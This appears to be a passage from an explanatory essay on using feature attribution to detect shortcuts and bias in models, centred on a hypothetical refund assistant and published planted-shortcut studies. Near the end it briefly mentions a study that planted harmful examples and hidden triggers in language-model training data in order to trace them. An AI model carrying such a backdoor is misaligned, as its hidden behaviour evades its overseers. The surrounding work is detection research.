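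Arcuschin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether a detected influence is illegitimate. For the shop, the table of permitted changes already settles this for nationality. If the engineer ran the same experiment on earlier refunds and found a large effect, the result would show that the model relies on them, but whether it should would remain undecided until someone completed the policy.

### Repairing the prompt

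The obvious repair is to add an instruction such as "Ignore the customer's nationality". Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested instructions like this on 65 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts, and compared the answers with those from prompts that mentioned neither. The figures are average distances from the truly blinded answers, in log-odds:

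| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The instructions also often made both models more likely to say yes, so part of the distance may come from a general shift unrelated to race or gender. A large distance in log-odds also doesn't always change a decision, since log-odds of 5 and 9 both mean a probability above 99%. Still, the engineer can't assume that an assistant told to ignore a line will behave as if the line weren't there.

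Deleting the line is more reliable because, as Christian and Mazor note of blinding, deleted information can't influence the response. But removing all of the information is difficult. When GPT-4.1 wrote a blinded version of a request, it never stated the person's race or gender, but it kept gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of cases. The customer's name or address in the shop's profile might still suggest nationality.

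The purchase date can't simply be deleted. If the assistant misuses it, ordinary software could count the days instead and give the assistant a line such as "Within the refund period: yes". If consumer law gave customers in some countries extra time, the software could apply that law too, and the assistant wouldn't need to see the country.

After the repair, the engineer should measure the failure rate on new requests with both the old and new prompts. Rerunning only the 120 wrong refusals would exaggerate the benefit, because the engineer selected them for being wrong. If the assistant refuses those requests in 70% of new runs, a repair that does nothing would still appear to correct about 36 of them.

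Suppose the old prompt wrongly refuses 240 of 2,000 new requests and the repaired prompt wrongly refuses 180. The repair corrects 100 wrong refusals and adds 40 new ones. The wrong-refusal rate falls from 12% to 9%, with a standard error of about 0.6 points on the difference. Nationality therefore explains perhaps a quarter of the original wrong refusals, and the engineer has to look for other causes of the rest. If the rate had stayed at 12%, removing nationality might still have been worthwhile, but nationality wouldn't have explained the failures.

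The engineer should also count wrongly granted refunds and report the results for each group of customers, because a repair can narrow the gap between groups by lowering accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender predicted the answer. Hiding the shortcut words during training narrowed the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9. The gap narrowed because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%, while accuracy for men barely changed, from 94.0% to 93.3%.

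## How well attribution finds shortcuts nobody suspected

The nationality experiment tests a suspicion that the engineer already has. Testing whether attribution would expose a shortcut that nobody had thought of is harder, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in an ordinary model. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut. They train a model on data in which an irrelevant mark predicts the answer, confirm that the model relies on the mark, and then check whether explanations reveal it.

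### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up words in film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and trained classifiers on a mixture of marked and ordinary texts. The shortcut took one of three forms:

- One word gave away the label.
- One word gave away the label, but only if a second planted word was also in the text.
- Two planted words gave away the label by their order.

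In the marked test texts, the label depended only on the planted words. Classifiers trained on the mixture got almost all of these texts right, while those trained on the original data got half right, no better than guessing. The researchers therefore knew which words mattered.

They then counted how many of the top places in each attribution ranking went to planted words. For one-word shortcuts they looked at the top place, and for the others at the top two. These are the results for BERT, as ranges over three datasets:

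| Planted shortcut | LIME, 100 runs | LIME, 3,000 runs | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 67–91% | 98–100% | 99% |
| One word that needs a second | 54–80% | 59–88% | 87–99% |
| Two words in order | 44–71% | 71–78% | 96–100% |

LIME was the only method compared that needs no access to the model's internals. With enough runs, it almost always found a single word, but it was less reliable with two. A score of 50% in the lower rows can mean that a method always finds one word and misses the other, which may not be enough for an engineer to recognize the rule.

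The gradient method's success depended on details an engineer might not think to check. It measures the length of each word's gradient. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient's components instead, precision on BERT fell to between 34% and 46%. Using the length worked well on BERT, but on an older type of network it usually found only about half of the planted words in two-word shortcuts. An engineer who didn't know the shortcut in advance couldn't tell which version to trust.

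Every marked test text contained the whole shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show how well the methods would find a rare one. It measured where the planted words ranked, but didn't test whether a person looking at the rankings would have noticed anything wrong.

### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues addressed the second question with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. They classified a model as relying on the mark if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time, and as clean if this happened less than 10% of the time.

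The researchers tested four gradient-based attribution methods. They scored the visual similarity of pairs of explanations on a scale where 1 means identical. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

| What they compared | Good result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known signal:** the shortcut model's explanation of a marked image, and a map of the mark alone | High | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
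| **Unknown signal:** the shortcut model's and a clean model's explanations of an unmarked image | Low | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| **False alarm:** the shortcut model's and a clean model's explanations of a marked image | Low | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

The methods pointed to the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but they did so even for clean models that ignored it. They mostly failed to pick out the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the methods don't reveal a tag when the engineer has only unmarked images, though the numbers alone are weak support for this. In the tag experiments, the similarity between the two models' explanations was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, so the explanations looked quite different. But two clean models trained from different random starting points might also have different explanations, and without that comparison it is hard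 to say whether 0.35 is low enough for an engineer to notice a problem.

Their study with 200 participants is more direct evidence. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and only some of them had heard that it might rely on a spurious signal. The median ratings were:

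| Explanation | Clean model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attributions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, participants did not reject the shortcut model, whichever explanation they saw. Attributions lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, which suggests only some doubt. Even with a warning, participants rejected the model only when they saw concept scores. These scores use example images of a concept, such as stripes, to measure how strongly the model's output responds to it. To use this method, someone must therefore already suspect a specific concept, much as in the nationality experiment.

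The false alarms are probably less of a problem for attributions from reruns. If the assistant ignores a line of the prompt, deleting that line has no true effect, apart from any disturbance caused by the edit itself. The problem with blur is more likely to occur here too, because some features of a prompt are also spread out. Suppose the assistant refuses more refunds to customers who make spelling mistakes. Deleting one sentence of a message leaves the mistakes in all the others, so no sentence gets a high attribution. Replacing the whole message would change the decision, but the engineer would not find this odd, because they expect the message to have a high attribution. Correcting the spelling would reveal the problem, but the engineer would have to think of trying it.

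### Signals that people can't see

Later the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to this work in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first tested the similarity measures on two sets of artificial explanations. In the ideal set, the shortcut model's maps highlighted a planted stripe and the clean model's maps highlighted the shape in the picture. The other set was pure noise. On the measure for unknown signals, the ideal explanations scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. Because this measure barely separates perfect explanations from useless ones, it can't show that real explanations fail.

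Their alternative is to train a classifier to detect shortcut models from their explanations. For each planted mark, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 60, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. With attributions from integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of pictures and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, it was right at least 98% of the time even for unmarked pictures from classes unrelated to the mark. The researchers could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those explanations.

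The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they address different questions. Cardozo and colleagues show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, while participants in the earlier study had to notice the shortcut by looking. The classifier also had a large advantage, because it was trained on 140 labeled models, and those with a shortcut all relied on the same mark it later had to detect. An engineer with one refund assistant and no idea what is wrong has no such collection and couldn't build one without knowing the shortcut. The result suggests that better tools could extract more from attributions, but it doesn't contradict the finding that attributions give little help to people who don't already suspect a particular shortcut.

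### Tests since 2025

The closest test of *combined* attributions is Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026). It tried spectral relevance analysis, which clusters attributions, on nine versions of five image tasks. In eight of the versions, the training and validation data had 1,000 images, and very few of them broke the shortcut. For example, if a bright background nearly always went with one class, only ten images of the other class had one.

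The problem was hard to see from ordinary accuracy. One model scored 97.5% on its validation images but 51.1% on a test set where the shortcut no longer worked, and under 2% on the worst of the four groups in that set.

Clustering produced usable groups for five of the nine versions. It worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of the background in a simple artificial picture. In one version of a task about smiling faces, where the shortcut was the strength of a watermark, only six of the 30 images it put in one of the rare groups belonged there. For hair color, where the shortcut was gender, it found no reliable groups.

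Even these results may be too favorable. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers adjusted the settings, plotted the results many times and drew most of the groups by hand. They knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups.

Some of the failures are encouraging because the images grouped by patterns that nobody had planted and that could be real shortcuts. In the hair-color task, the images often grouped by background color. In a task about cancer in tissue samples, they grouped by whether a black bar covered part of the image, and the few images with the bar all showed healthy tissue. Such clusters give the engineer something to test, though not necessarily the most harmful shortcut.

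Delzer and Bender also compared five ways of repairing the models. The most consistent one doesn't need groups. It makes small changes to each image until the model's decision flips, and an expert judges whether the correct answer has also changed. In the experiments, a second model trained on balanced data stood in for the expert. If the correct answer hasn't changed, the edit has exposed a mistake, and the method adds the edited image to the training data with its correct label. This gave the highest average accuracy over the four groups in six of the nine versions, raising it from 51.1% to 94.5% in one of them, but it made no difference in another.

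The engineer could use the first half of this method on the refund assistant. A language model would make small edits to a request until the decision flipped, and the engineer would compare each edit that flipped the decision with the table of permitted changes. Unlike metamorphic testing, which starts from a list of changes, this search could find a change that nobody had listed.

There is less evidence for language models. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and studied a language model that classified the reviews. A new attribution method separated the planted names from other words better than existing methods did, but it relies on the model's attention heads, which customers of a closed model can't inspect. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted harmful examples and hidden triggers in the training data of three text-generating models. It then looked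 for the training examples responsible for the bad behavior, not for parts of the prompt.

Other recent tests don't plant a shortcut. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) checks whether removing highly ranked text makes the original output less likely, and the biography experiment in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* uses a similar test. The malicious instructions in the *TracLLM* experiments are closer to a planted shortcut, but that method looks for the cause of one output at a time. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that plants a shortcut in a generative model and combines attributions over many prompts to find it.

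### The impossibility theorems

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- **Linearity.** If the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution is what it would be for its own function alone.

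SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Now suppose someone wants to use an attribution to decide whether small changes to a feature affect the output. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly flagging a model that responds to the feature, and specificity is the probability of correctly clearing one that doesn't, each for the least favorable model. The main theorem states that for any rule based only on the attributions,

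specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A rule that flags 90% of the models that respond to the feature may therefore also flag up to 90% of those that don't. In that worst case, the rule is no better than flagging 90% of all models at random.

An example with one feature shows why. Two assistants decide refunds only by the order's price, and both refuse a $50 order half the time. Completeness requires the price's attribution to equal 0.5 minus the average refusal rate over the baseline orders. The first assistant refuses at the same rate for every price from $40 to $60 but averages 0.2 over the baseline orders, so the price gets an attribution of 0.3. The second assistant's refusal rate climbs steeply around $50 but averages 0.5 over the baseline orders, so the price gets 0. A slight change in price would affect only the second assistant's refusal rate, but the price gets a nonzero attribution only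 for the first, because the attributions depend on how the assistants treat orders that cost much more or much less.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary over a range around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the engineer is asking about. The proof is for continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. The set of possible models must also include ones that behave in any given way near the input and differently elsewhere, as neural networks can. If the engineer knew that the model was a simple weighted sum, the attributions would be reliable.

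This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are useless for the models people actually train. The researchers also tested small networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

For the refund assistant, the theorem is a reason for caution when using Shapley values to judge, for example, whether a slightly later purchase date would change the decision. It doesn't cover leave-one-out, which isn't complete, as the receipt rule showed. It also doesn't apply directly to whether a section is present or absent, because a mask has only two values for each section. Most importantly, it limits only what anyone can infer from an attribution. The engineer can still measure the effect of a different purchase date by changing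 the date and rerunning the assistant.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such direct tests work if the output can't change too abruptly. Suppose the output changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the feature, and the engineer wants to detect an effect of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. With *n* randomly chosen edits, the test never flags a model that ignores the feature, and its sensitivity is

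1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ.

For *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five edits are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. If the effect could depend on any combination of ten features, researchers need about 20,000 evaluations for a similar guarantee, so they need far fewer evaluations if they already know which features to test. The formula also assumes that the output doesn't vary randomly and that the feature has a smooth scale, but often neither is true of text.

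### What a batch adds

A larger batch makes it more likely that an unsuspected cue appears at all. If a cue is present in a share *q* of prompts, the probability that it appears at least once in *n* random prompts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a cue occurs in 0.1% of prompts, a set of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of containing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 3,000 prompts. An engineer needs something closer to five appearances to see a pattern, and a 95% chance of at least that many requires about 9,200 prompts.

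Attribution can't find a cue that never appears in the prompts. Suppose the assistant would refuse any customer who wrote in Portuguese, but the shop had no such customers yet. Attribution would miss this, whether it covered 1,000 prompts or a million, until the shop started selling in Brazil.

Even when a rare cue does appear, it barely changes the mean attribution, so the engineer should also look at the largest attributions. If random error has a standard deviation of 0.1, an irrelevant section's attribution will rarely exceed 0.4 in any of 1,000 prompts, so a single attribution of 0.9 would stand out.

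One such prompt isn't evidence of a pattern, but the engineer can create more examples. If the unusual profile contains the note "prefers phone contact", they can copy that note into 100 other profiles and count the refusals. The engineer gets the suspicion from the batch, and can then test it directly even if the note is rare there.

Attributing only the failures also takes fewer calls. If the cue always causes a wrong refusal, and 12% of all requests are wrongly refused, the cue causes one wrong refusal in 120. A sample of about 360 wrong refusals then has a 95% chance of including at least one caused by the cue. Finding that many still requires grading about 3,000 decisions, but the engineer needs to compute attributions for only 360 of them. At 120 calls per request, that takes 43,200 calls instead of 360,000. Comparing the failures with successes would take additional calls.

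The engineer can also deliberately choose prompts that cover rare cases. They can list the values of every field in the profile, along with the languages and lengths of the messages, and take 20 requests with each rare value from the full logs. Listing the values is much easier than guessing which one the assistant misuses, but this method still misses anything nobody recorded as a field, such as spelling or tone.

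### Planting a shortcut in the shop's own prompt

Since published tests don't settle how well the whole procedure works, the shop could run its own test. One engineer changes the worked examples so that every gift-wrapped order among them ends in a refusal. Following the logic of Bastings and colleagues, the engineer confirms that the assistant now refuses many more gift-wrapped orders than it did with the original examples. A colleague who doesn't know about the change then receives 1,000 prompts and has to find the fault.

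Repeating this with different cues would show which kinds the procedure misses. The cues should range from common to rare, and some should be spread through the message like the spelling mistakes. A few batches should contain no planted cue, to show how often the colleague reports a fault that isn't there. A shortcut that comes from worked examples may be easier to find than one the model learned in training, because deleting the examples removes it. If the colleague misses most of the planted cues, a clean result on the shop's real prompts shouldn't reassure it.
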